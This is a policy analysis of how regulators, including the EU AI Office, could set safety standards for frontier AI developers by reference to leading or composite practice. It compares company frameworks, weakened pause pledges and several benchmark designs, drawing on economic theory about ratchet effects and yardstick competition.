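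It is also unclear whether "state of the art" applies to a safety framework as a whole or to each of its parts. If it applies to the whole, a company could argue that matching Anthropic's framework, which scored 34% in SaferAI's study, is enough. If it applies to each part, the standard would be at least as high as the 54% peer ceiling. The second reading fits the definitions better, because they refer to individual measures and methods.

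For weight security, the code bases its standard on the attackers a company must withstand, not on other developers' security. A company must protect against insiders and against an outside group of about ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the attack. These outsiders closely match the attackers at level 3 on RAND's scale. A company must also prepare for any stronger attackers it expects.

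Companies can replace most of the listed security measures with others that achieve the same objective. For instance, a company could control access to the weights in an unusual way if this kept intruders out equally well. But it couldn't replace encryption with better staff training, because the two have different objectives.

The code also limits offsetting between risks, so excellent protection against cyberattacks can't make up for poor protection against biological weapons. A company must show that each systemic risk it has identified is acceptable, and that the overall risk is too. It must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; large cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

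Each of these four risks can involve more than one route to harm. For example, someone could use either a stolen model or the company's public service to build a biological weapon. A company might therefore try to offset weak security with strong classifiers within that one risk, but the separate security requirements make this harder.

### Who decides what is state of the art

The code doesn't specify who settles disputes about the state of the art. The Future Society's *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* (2026) summarises a proposal that the think tank wrote with the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. In their view, a practice becomes best practice when companies accept it, but the state of the art should depend on a wider group of experts. A university or an independent evaluator could advance the state of the art by publishing a reproducible method.

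Under one proposal, a measure would qualify as state of the art if companies can adopt it with existing technology, it offers the best available balance of effectiveness and burden, and outsiders can check the claims made for it. The EU's AI Office, which supervises these companies, would assess new measures, with help from a panel of scientists when needed, and then keep a register of the current state of the art.

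Such a register would be close to an official composite. It would set a public list of areas, and requiring outside checks would exclude many empty promises. But The Future Society proposes assessing measures one at a time, so the AI Office would also need to test whether one company could carry them all out together.

The AI Office could start the register with evaluation methods before other areas are ready, because the code already requires state-of-the-art methods and researchers can reproduce each other's results. Security for model weights would be harder to cover, because a detailed public entry might help thieves. The Future Society suggests restricting access to sensitive details.

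### Comparisons between models

One clause in the code lets a company skip some requirements if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model. This looks more like a whole-developer benchmark, but it compares models, one systemic risk at a time, so a model could qualify on cyberattacks and fail on biological weapons.

The new model qualifies only if the company can't foresee any materially different way for it to cause the harm, it scores no higher than the reference on relevant capability tests, and the company knows of no other difference that would materially increase the risk. A model that qualifies doesn't need outside evaluation for that risk. If it qualifies for every risk, the company can also skip the six-monthly updates to its safety report.

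A company will usually have to compare the new model with one of its own. It can use a competitor's model only if it has all the information needed for a full risk assessment, including the weights. A lagging developer therefore has little chance to use the clause to argue that its model is as safe as Anthropic's.

However, the clause could let a company's standards slip. The reference model must either have been on the market before the code came out in July 2025 or have gone through the full assessment. A model that skipped outside evaluation because it was similar to an older one can still complete the rest of that assessment, and could then apparently serve as the reference for the next model. The code lets companies disregard minor gains in capability that don't materially increase the risk, but several such gains could add up over a series of models that no outsider had tested. If a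 reference model loses its status, the company has six months to find another or meet the full requirements.

A second comparison is with models whose weights anyone can download. The code exempts a model from all its security requirements if at least one such model is more capable, because a thief gains little by stealing a model when a better one is free.

Under this exemption, one developer's decision to publish a model's weights can remove another's duty to guard its own. Bengio and colleagues reported in November 2025 that downloadable models were less than a year behind the leading ones. If the lag stays that short, the security requirements for a typical frontier model will end within about a year of its release. This is reasonable for obsolete models, but an older model could still be better than any downloadable one at something dangerous, such as planning laboratory work, even if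 it is worse overall. The AI Office should therefore compare dangerous capabilities separately before accepting that a model is exempt.

### American laws and the White House accord

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, holds large frontier developers to the safety frameworks they publish. A framework must describe how the company incorporates "industry-consensus best practices", but the law doesn't require the company to match them. According to Stelling and colleagues, a company can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, although it is unclear what counts as a violation.

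A company that promises more therefore takes on more legal risk. In the frameworks SaferAI scored, Amazon named specific encryption standards, while xAI stated only that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards". If the law applied to both companies, a prosecutor could check whether Amazon used the encryption it named but would struggle to prove xAI had broken its promise. SB 53 also lets a company weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

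The law still helps by making it riskier for developers to quietly break their promises and by giving outsiders better information for comparing companies. But it does little to raise a lagging developer's standards, because each developer writes its own.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, follows much the same approach. Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028. Audits would make it harder for a company to ignore its framework, but if auditors use that framework as their standard, a company with weak promises could pass every year.

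The voluntary accord that Donald Trump signed with six technology companies in September 2026 is weaker still. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). All six companies could adopt these without matching one another's safeguards.

These rules are typical. Bengio and colleagues found that the few official frameworks for general-purpose AI focus mostly on transparency and risk assessment. Legislators can require both without deciding how good a classifier has to be.

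| Rule | Status | Basis for judging a developer |
|---|---|---|
| EU code, best practice | Voluntary way to help show compliance with binding duties | Methods accepted by other developers, area by area |
| EU code, state of the art | Same | Leading research and practice, area by area |
| EU code, similar models | Same | A reference model, one risk at a time |
| EU code, weight security | Same | Fixed kinds of attacker, with an exemption based on downloadable models |
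| California's SB 53 | In force | The developer's own promises |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | The developer's own promises |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Audits from 2028 | Probably the developer's own promises |
| White House accord | Voluntary | No comparison between developers |

Of the regulators covered here, only the AI Office has a clear way to hold lagging developers to leading practice. It could do so without a new law, because the code already refers to practices that will change over time, but it would need to specify what those practices are.

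### Company policies that refer to competitors

Several developers measure their own risk against what competitors have done. They consider marginal risk, which is how much a company's model adds to the danger that already exists. If a rival has released a model that helps people make biological weapons, a second model with the same ability may add little danger.

| Policy | What triggers the comparison | What the company compares |
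|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | A decision to deploy a model | The added risk relative to competitors |
| Meta, the version SaferAI scored | A model that "would uniquely enable execution of a threat scenario" | The model's abilities and what is available elsewhere |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards | Safeguards for one kind of dangerous capability |
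| Anthropic, version 2.2 | Another developer reaches a dangerous capability without equivalent safeguards | All the safeguards required for that capability |

None of these clauses compares companies' individual safeguards, such as classifiers, or their entire safety programmes. OpenAI's and Anthropic's clauses fall in between, covering all the protections against one kind of danger. Meta's mainly concerns what models can do. Google DeepMind's is the vaguest, since the company says it assesses risk "holistically" without giving a method. The previous version of its policy had no such clause.

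The clauses differ in how far they let standards fall. OpenAI said it would lower its safeguards only if this didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to announce the change and to stay more protective than the other developer. Anthropic said it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", reasoning that "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". It set no minimum, though it promised to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act.

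Anthropic replaced that policy in February 2026. Under version 3, it would no longer pause development if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). This condition depends on Anthropic's lead, so even a competitor with excellent safeguards could give it a reason to continue by being close behind. Meta has also published a fuller framework since SaferAI's study, so its earlier wording may no longer apply.

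Marginal risk is a sensible idea for some kinds of misuse. A criminal who can already get dangerous instructions from one public model gains little from a second, unless the second is cheaper, easier to use or more capable. The argument is much weaker for loss of control, because a second model that escapes its developer's supervision is a new danger whatever the first one does.

Small increases in risk can add up, too. Suppose existing models carry a 2% yearly risk of catastrophe, and five developers each add 0.4 percentage points by weakening their safeguards. Each can truthfully say that its contribution is small, but together they double the risk to 4%.

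### Downward drift

Standards that depend on competitors can fall when one competitor weakens its safeguards. Stelling and colleagues cite researchers who worry that this could lead developers to weaken their safeguards collectively. The company clauses are especially vulnerable because the least careful rival can trigger them. Suppose four developers have safeguards that score 80 out of 100, and a fifth releases an equally dangerous model with safeguards that score 40. Under a clause like OpenAI's, the other four might each justify dropping to 41.

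Benchmarks based on leading practice are safer because they fall only if a leader weakens its safeguards, not if a laggard does. When a leader does so, the effect differs between the safeguard-by-safeguard and whole-developer benchmarks.

The invented developers from earlier illustrate this. Alder is best overall and Birch is second. In the first case below, each of Alder's scores falls by four points, and Alder remains narrowly ahead of Birch. In the second, only Alder's security score changes, falling from 90 to 50.

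| Benchmark | Weight security | Misuse classifiers | Outside evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composite, originally | 90 | 85 | 80 |
| Composite, after Alder's small cuts | 86 | 85 | 80 |
| Composite, after Alder's security fails | 55 | 85 | 80 |
| Whole-developer, originally | 90 | 60 | 45 |
| Whole-developer, after Alder's small cuts | 86 | 56 | 41 |
| Whole-developer, after Alder's security fails | 50 | 85 | 45 |

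The small cuts lower the whole-developer benchmark in every area, but they lower the composite only in security, the one area where Alder leads. Alder could keep lowering the whole-developer benchmark until its total dropped below Birch's 60.

When Alder's security fails, Birch becomes the best developer overall. The whole-developer standard for security drops by 40 points, but the standard for classifiers rises by 25 because Birch's are better. A lagging developer that had spent a year copying Alder's security would have to work on classifiers instead.

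The composite's security standard also drops a long way, to 55, the score of Dogwood, which has the lowest total of any developer. A composite's stability therefore depends on the second-best practice in each area, so a regulator should pay special attention to areas where one developer is far ahead.

For example, Amazon leads on containment commitments in SaferAI's study. If it withdrew them, the composite standard could fall from 74% to Microsoft's 49%. The whole-developer benchmark wouldn't change, because it is based on Anthropic, which has the highest total. A standard based on one company isn't affected when other companies weaken their commitments, but nothing keeps it from falling if that company weakens its own.

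In other areas, if one company weakened a commitment, another company's commitment would keep the composite from weakening. Google DeepMind's earlier framework set one threshold at AI research that progressed about twice as fast as in 2020 to 2024. Version 3.0 removed the figure and referred only to "historical rates". When SaferAI scored the companies, OpenAI still had a numerical threshold, which was a major model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. A composite could therefore still require a numerical threshold.

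xAI weakened its framework in 2025 as well. In February, it committed to having outsiders test its safeguards by attacking them. By August, it said only that it "may" give outside testers fuller versions of its publications. Neither xAI nor Google DeepMind explained its changes clearly, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the company had learned something or just wanted more freedom. The EU code deals with part of this problem by requiring a record of how and why a framework has changed.

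### Weakened pause pledges

A composite has little protection if the leaders all weaken the same commitment. This seems to have happened with pledges to pause development. The experts who graded companies for the Future of Life Institute in 2026 called the weakening of these pledges a "moving goalpost" and said it had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

As Axios noted, the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk, and several of its graders share its concerns. Those graders may judge a retreat more harshly than other experts would. But Anthropic openly dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally, so the change itself isn't in doubt.

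Before these changes, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI shared SaferAI's top score of 50% for promising to halt development when safeguards fall short. According to the institute, all but xAI have since weakened that promise. If those three scores fell and xAI's didn't, the composite would still be 50%, but only because of xAI's promise.

That promise is weak, because xAI wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks were "material and unjustifiable". The institute found no procedure linking xAI's danger thresholds to its decisions to release models. If an auditor rejected xAI's commitment as well, the standard would fall to 25% or less, since none of the other eight companies scored higher. A whole-developer benchmark would do no better, because Anthropic and OpenAI, the only plausible leaders, have both weakened their pledges.

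The companies have a serious reason for making pauses conditional. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include several of these developers, argues that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage if its competitors go ahead with weaker safeguards. That company could lose customers and researchers while the public remained exposed to the competitors' models. Anthropic faced a milder version of this problem when it began keeping business customers' data to look for misuse and OpenAI promised not to.

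This is a good argument against expecting one company to hold back indefinitely on its own, but a much weaker one against a standard that a regulator applies to every developer, since competitors would then face the same requirement. Developers would still be at some disadvantage if a competitor in another country could ignore the rule. The Forum also represents companies that benefit from flexible rules, which is a reason to ask for evidence that a particular safeguard would lose them business.

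Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind have all spoken in favour of a possible slowdown or pause. According to the Future of Life Institute, they would act only if leading companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time on terms that everyone could verify. None has committed to going first. The proposals also leave open what would trigger a pause, what would end it and who would decide.

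The EU code is stricter on paper. Companies that sign it agree to continue developing, releasing or using a model only if its systemic risks are acceptable, with no exception if a competitor goes ahead. But each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk. A company that has abandoned its pause pledge could try to write the same flexibility into those criteria, and the AI Office would have to decide whether to accept them.

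## Can the two benchmarks be combined?

A regulator can combine the two benchmarks in at least four ways. It can require leading protection against each route to harm but let developers choose their own mix of layers. It can start with the best developer's standard and move to the composite benchmark by a fixed date. It can make the composite the default and let a developer depart from it by proving that its alternative protects equally well. Or it can use the composite only for practices that are cheap to copy. No AI regulator has tried any of these, so the details are inferences, partly from rules in other industries.

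Dogwood, the invented lagging developer, shows how the designs differ. It scores 55 on weight security, 30 on misuse classifiers and 50 on outside evaluation. In the same order, the composite's scores are 90, 85 and 80, and those of Alder, the best developer overall, are 90, 60 and 45. Suppose that a classifier's score is the percentage of misuse attempts it stops, and that none of the developers has a second layer of protection against misuse. Under each design, Dogwood has a year to meet the design's first requirements.

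### Leading protection on each route

Under the first design, the regulator lists the routes to harm and finds out which developer protects best against each one, counting all its layers of safeguards together. The best developer's level of protection on each route becomes the minimum for everyone. Developers can trade one layer for another on the same route, but they can't offset weaker protection on one route with stronger protection on another.

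Dogwood would have to raise its weight security to 90. On misuse, Birch leads because its classifier lets only 15% of attempts through. Dogwood could match that with a weaker classifier. If it raised its classifier to 60 and added account monitoring that stopped 62.5% of the remaining attempts, 15% (0.4 × 0.375) would get through.

Outside evaluation shows whether Dogwood's mix of safeguards works, though it doesn't block a route by itself. Dogwood therefore shouldn't be able to trade it for something else. The regulator would set the requirement for outside evaluation at Cedar's 80.

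This design works best for misuse of a public service, because testers can attack all the layers at once and measure what gets through. It works less well for theft, where outsiders have little to measure. It also depends heavily on the regulator's list, since any route missing from it has no minimum. If Dogwood's monitoring caught only what the classifier already stopped, 40% of attempts would get through instead of 15%, so the regulator would also have to test the layers together.

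### The best developer now, the composite later

The second design requires Dogwood to match Alder's scores in the first year and the composite by a later date. Dogwood would first need to gain 35 points on security and 30 on classifiers. It would then need another 25 points on classifiers and 30 on outside evaluation to reach the composite.

Energy regulators have used several timetables for closing this kind of gap. Pollitt says a regulator could cut the revenue of an electricity company that is 80% efficient to the efficient level in the first year, or ask it to close half the gap over five years, or about two percentage points a year. In Britain's price control for 2000 to 2005, companies had to remove 75% of their measured inefficiency by the second year. On that schedule, Dogwood would need 78.75 on classifiers and 72.5 on outside evaluation by the end of its second year. It could reach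 the full composite in the third.

This timetable is most useful while nobody knows whether one company can run all the leading safeguards together. Dogwood first has to match a set of safeguards that a real company already runs, and the regulator can meanwhile test the full composite with a willing developer. A change of leader also does less damage than it would under a pure whole-developer benchmark. If Birch overtook Alder, the immediate standard for security would drop to 50, but Dogwood's work on security would still count towards the composite.

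However, the public remains exposed to Alder's weak spots in the meantime. After the first year, 40% of misuse attempts would still get through at Dogwood. Developers would also have a reason to lobby for a later deadline, and leading practice could change so much in three years that the target no longer made sense. The regulator would need to update the target regularly without moving the date. It would also need to forbid cuts to existing safeguards, because Dogwood could otherwise lower its outside evaluation from 50 to Alder's 45 in the first year.

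### The composite with a right to depart

Under the third design, Dogwood must meet the composite in every area unless it can prove that another method protects equally well. American aviation law similarly lets the Federal Aviation Administration approve an aircraft that breaks one of its design rules if other features provide an "equivalent level of safety".

The payment card industry has a more detailed version in its security standard, PCI DSS, which sets out how shops, banks and other businesses must protect card data. A business that can't meet a requirement as written, because of a genuine technical or business constraint, can use a "compensating control" instead. The substitute must serve the same purpose just as rigorously and cover any extra risk from not meeting the original requirement. It must also go beyond the standard's other requirements, so a business can't excuse one missing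 control by pointing to another that it needed anyway. An assessor checks the substitute every year.

That rule against double counting would be valuable for AI. Suppose the composite also required account monitoring that stops 50% of the attempts a classifier misses. With a classifier that stops 85% of attempts, only 7.5% would get through. If Dogwood wanted to keep its classifier at 60%, it couldn't make up the difference by citing the monitoring that every developer must have. To match that 7.5%, it would need monitoring that stopped 81.25% of the attempts its classifier missed (0.4 × 0.1875 = 0.075).

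Dogwood could end up with the same safeguards under this design as under the first one, but the burden of proof is different. If the evidence is unclear, the composite applies and Dogwood has to improve its classifier. The design is a good choice for unusual products, such as a model that only invited users can reach, because the regulator doesn't have to foresee every one when it writes the rules.

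However, equal protection is often hard to prove, especially for weight security. A regulator with a small staff might approve weak substitutes because it couldn't refute a developer's technical case. Large companies could also afford better applications than small ones, which adds to the worry that strict standards protect large incumbents. If the regulator published each decision and its reasons, leaving out details that would help an attacker, smaller developers could reuse arguments it had already accepted.

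### The composite for practices that are cheap to copy

The fourth design uses the best practice in each area as the benchmark only where copying it takes few resources. For safeguards that take many resources or affect one another, Dogwood has to match the best developer overall.

Appointing an executive in charge of risk is a good example of a practice that is easy to adopt. Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic 75% for documenting such a role, and gave G42, Cohere and Microsoft 25% each for mentioning a related one. Any of the other companies could appoint a risk officer within months, without waiting for new research.

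With the scores in that study, the design gives a standard between the two benchmarks. It would use the peer ceiling of 75% for risk governance and Anthropic's scores of 26%, 21% and 41% for the other three dimensions. The average is about 41%, compared with 34% for Anthropic and 54% for the full composite. The regulator would get about a third of the difference between the two benchmarks from measures that mostly need staff and procedures.

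Dogwood would have to match Alder on security and classifiers. If the regulator classed outside evaluation as cheap, Dogwood would also have to match Cedar's 80. But only part of outside evaluation is cheap. Letting evaluators publish costs little, while testing a model without its usual safeguards requires careful containment. The regulator might therefore have to treat the cheap and expensive parts separately. Developers would also have an incentive to exaggerate the cost of anything they didn't want to do.

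A more serious problem is that some of the most important safeguards are expensive. Dogwood's classifier would have to reach only 60, and this design, unlike the second, sets no date for reaching 85. The result also depends on which developer is best overall. If Birch replaced Alder in that position, the standard for weight security would be 50, which Dogwood already meets.

### The same developer under all four

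| Design | Weight security | Misuse | Outside evaluation | Misuse getting through after a year | Later duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogwood today | 55 | Classifier at 30 | 50 | 70% | |
| Leading protection on each route | 90 | Any mix as good as Birch's, such as a classifier at 60 plus monitoring | 80 | 15% | Rise when a leader improves its protection of a route |
| Best developer now, composite later | 90 | Classifier at 60 | 50 | 40% | Classifier at 85 and evaluation at 80 by the third year |
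| Composite with a right to depart | 90 | Classifier at 85 or a proven equivalent | 80 | 15% | Review of any substitute each year |
| Composite for cheap practices | 90 | Classifier at 60 | 80 | 40% | Change with the best developer or the list of cheap practices |

The second design is the easiest in the first year, when Dogwood must gain 65 points. The third requires all 120 points at once unless Dogwood has an approved substitute. Dogwood could gain the same 95 points in the three areas under the first and fourth designs, but the first also requires it to add monitoring, which reduces the misuse that gets through from 40% to 15%.

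### Why a leader might hold back

All four designs use leading practice to set duties, so leaders have a reason to consider how their own improvements will affect their future duties. Economists have studied this problem in planned economies, where a factory that exceeded its target could expect a higher one the next year. Its manager had to weigh a bigger reward now against harder targets later. Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, called the use of current performance to set future targets an almost universal feature of economic planning.

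The effect can be strong. Suppose a factory earns a bonus of £100 for each unit above its target, and each year the planner raises the target by half of the previous year's excess. One extra unit this year raises next year's target by half a unit, the following year's by a quarter, and so on, if output otherwise stays on target. At an interest rate of 10%, the future bonuses the factory loses are worth about £83 today, so the extra unit is worth only about £17 to the factory.

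Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1983), in *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*, analysed a planner who can't see how productive a firm is and sets its rewards twice. The planner uses the firm's first-period output to set its second-period rewards. An efficient firm can produce as little as an inefficient one, giving up some reward now to get easier terms later. It will show its real ability only if it would lose more by hiding it than it would gain from the easier terms. In some cases, the planner therefore has to offer a larger first-period bonus than it would if it set rewards only once.

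The model fits AI developers only loosely. A factory hides its ability by producing less, but Birch could run a better classifier without telling anyone. The classifier would still protect the public, though Birch's rivals wouldn't learn from it. Under deep outside evaluation, auditors would see the new classifier, so Birch could avoid setting a new standard only by not using it or not building it.

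A leader already meets any standard based on its own practice, so the main drawback for Birch is that it couldn't drop its new classifier if the classifier later proved expensive or annoyed customers. Suppose publishing the classifier would bring in $10 million of extra business this year, but being unable to drop it would cost Birch $15 million next year. If Birch values next year's money at 90% of this year's, that cost is equivalent to $13.5 million today, so Birch wouldn't publish.

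A tougher standard can also help a leader by raising its competitors' costs. Puller (2006) modelled firms that can influence regulation through innovation, and found that their incentive to innovate depends on whether this "raise rivals' cost" effect is larger than the ratchet effect. If matching the classifier were so expensive for the other developers that Birch gained $8 million next year, worth $7.2 million today, publishing would bring in $17.2 million against a cost of $13.5 million, so Birch would publish.

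This motive can spread good safeguards, but it can also lead a company to promote a practice because its rivals would find it expensive. Easy promises are even more tempting, because a developer can use them to raise every competitor's duty while doing almost nothing itself. Counting only audited practices would remove most of that temptation.

The two benchmarks create these incentives for different developers. Under the composite, the leader in each area has to consider how its improvements affect the standard. Under the whole-developer benchmark, only the best developer overall has to do so, but its decisions affect the standard in every area. Under that benchmark, Birch could publish its classifier without changing anyone's duty, as long as it didn't overtake Alder overall.

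Competition can reduce holding back. *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2011) reports experiments in which firms could respond to workers' high output by demanding more or paying less. Ratchet effects were substantial, but almost vanished when there was competition in the labour market. This result may not carry over to AI safety rules, because a developer can't leave its regulator as easily as a worker can leave an employer who punishes good performance. Competition for customers who want safe models might still encourage developers to publish their best work.

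### Yardstick competition

One remedy is to base each company's standard on the performance of the others. Shleifer proposed this in *A Theory of Yardstick Competition* (1985) for monopolies such as local utilities, which have little reason to cut costs if the regulator then cuts their prices. Under his scheme, the price a firm receives depends on the costs of identical firms.

Suppose three such firms each have costs of £100 per customer, and the regulator pays each firm the average of the other two firms' costs. If one firm cuts its costs to £90, it still receives £100 and keeps the £10 difference. The others now receive £95, so they have to cut costs too or lose money. A firm's own savings don't lower the price it receives, and Shleifer showed that each firm then chooses the socially efficient amount of cost-cutting. His scheme can also allow for differences between firms that the regulator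 can observe.

A composite could work in a similar way. In each area, a developer would have to match the best score among the *other* developers. On classifiers, Birch would have to reach only Alder's 60, while everyone else would have to reach Birch's 85. If Birch improved to 95, its rivals would have to reach 95, but its own requirement would stay at 60 until one of them improved. Birch could therefore publish a new practice without immediately binding itself to it.

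The comparison with utilities is imperfect because Shleifer's efficient firm keeps the money it saves, whereas a developer with better safeguards than the law requires usually has higher costs. Basing its duty on other developers removes a penalty for leading but doesn't reward it. Because there are only a few frontier developers, they could also all hold back together, even without a formal agreement. Birch could still weaken its classifier from 85 to 60 the next day without breaking the rule.

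The evidence from utilities is mixed as well. Pollitt considers the current Dutch electricity rules, which use average costs across the industry, quite close to Shleifer's idea. Average costs fell at first, but mainly because the regulator lowered the return companies could earn on their investments. Costs have been rising since 2017.

Another remedy is to promise leaders that, for a fixed time, their improvements won't count against them. British-style price controls do this by setting the revenue formula in advance and letting companies keep the extra profit they make over three to five years. Freixas and colleagues found that a planner is never worse off if it can commit to its future rewards, because it can always commit to what it would have done anyway. But such promises can be hard to believe, because a new planner may not feel bound by an old one's plans, and new information may make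 everyone want to change them. Companies would also fear a tougher target in the next period, since Pollitt suggests that a regulator that has been too generous to a company can use its good results to set one.

For AI, a year would probably be long enough. The regulator could apply Birch's new standard to other developers as soon as an auditor confirmed that it worked, but leave Birch free to drop the practice during that year. The public would lose little, because only the developer that had gone further than the rest would have this freedom.

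### Standards that don't fall

After the trial year, the regulator could decide that a leader's retreat is not enough reason to lower the standard. This would stop the downward drift that affects both benchmarks. If Alder's security failed, for example, the composite would stay at 90 instead of dropping to the next-best score, and Alder would have to restore its old protection.

The rule makes leading riskier, since a company can't take back what it has shown to be possible. That is a good reason to begin with a trial year. The regulator could also wait until a second developer has used the practice successfully, though this would delay the standard if no other developer tried it.

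A bigger objection is that the rule could lock in mistakes. A top score may have been too generous, or a safeguard may turn out to do more harm than good. A better method may replace the original one. For example, if a regulator had permanently required Anthropic to store business customers' data for 30 days, it would have blocked the later system that leaves the data with the customer.

The regulator can avoid part of this problem by fixing the level of protection and leaving the method open. Stelling and colleagues argue that an explicit limit on acceptable risk gives outsiders a reference point for spotting any weakening. For classifiers, the level could be how long skilled attackers need to find a universal jailbreak. If attackers improved, a developer would have to strengthen its classifier to stay at the same level, which is reasonable because its users would otherwise pose a greater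 danger.

American environmental and energy laws show two ways to write such a rule. The Clean Water Act generally prevents regulators from weakening a plant's discharge limit when they renew its permit. Exceptions can cover new information, technical mistakes in the old permit, and plants that installed the required equipment, ran it properly and still couldn't meet the limit. The federal law on appliance efficiency is stricter. In 2004, a federal appeals court relied on it to stop the Energy Department from replacing a published standard for air conditioners with a weaker one.

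The Clean Water Act is the better model for frontier AI, where the evidence is thin and some early standards will be wrong. A regulator could lower a standard if new tests showed that the original score was too high, that the safeguard caused harm, or that competent developers couldn't meet the standard after a serious attempt. Whoever wanted the reduction would have to supply the evidence. A leading developer's decision to weaken or drop its safeguard wouldn't be enough by itself, but the regulator should still ask for the reasons, because a company that has run a safeguard for a year may be the first to discover that it doesn't work.
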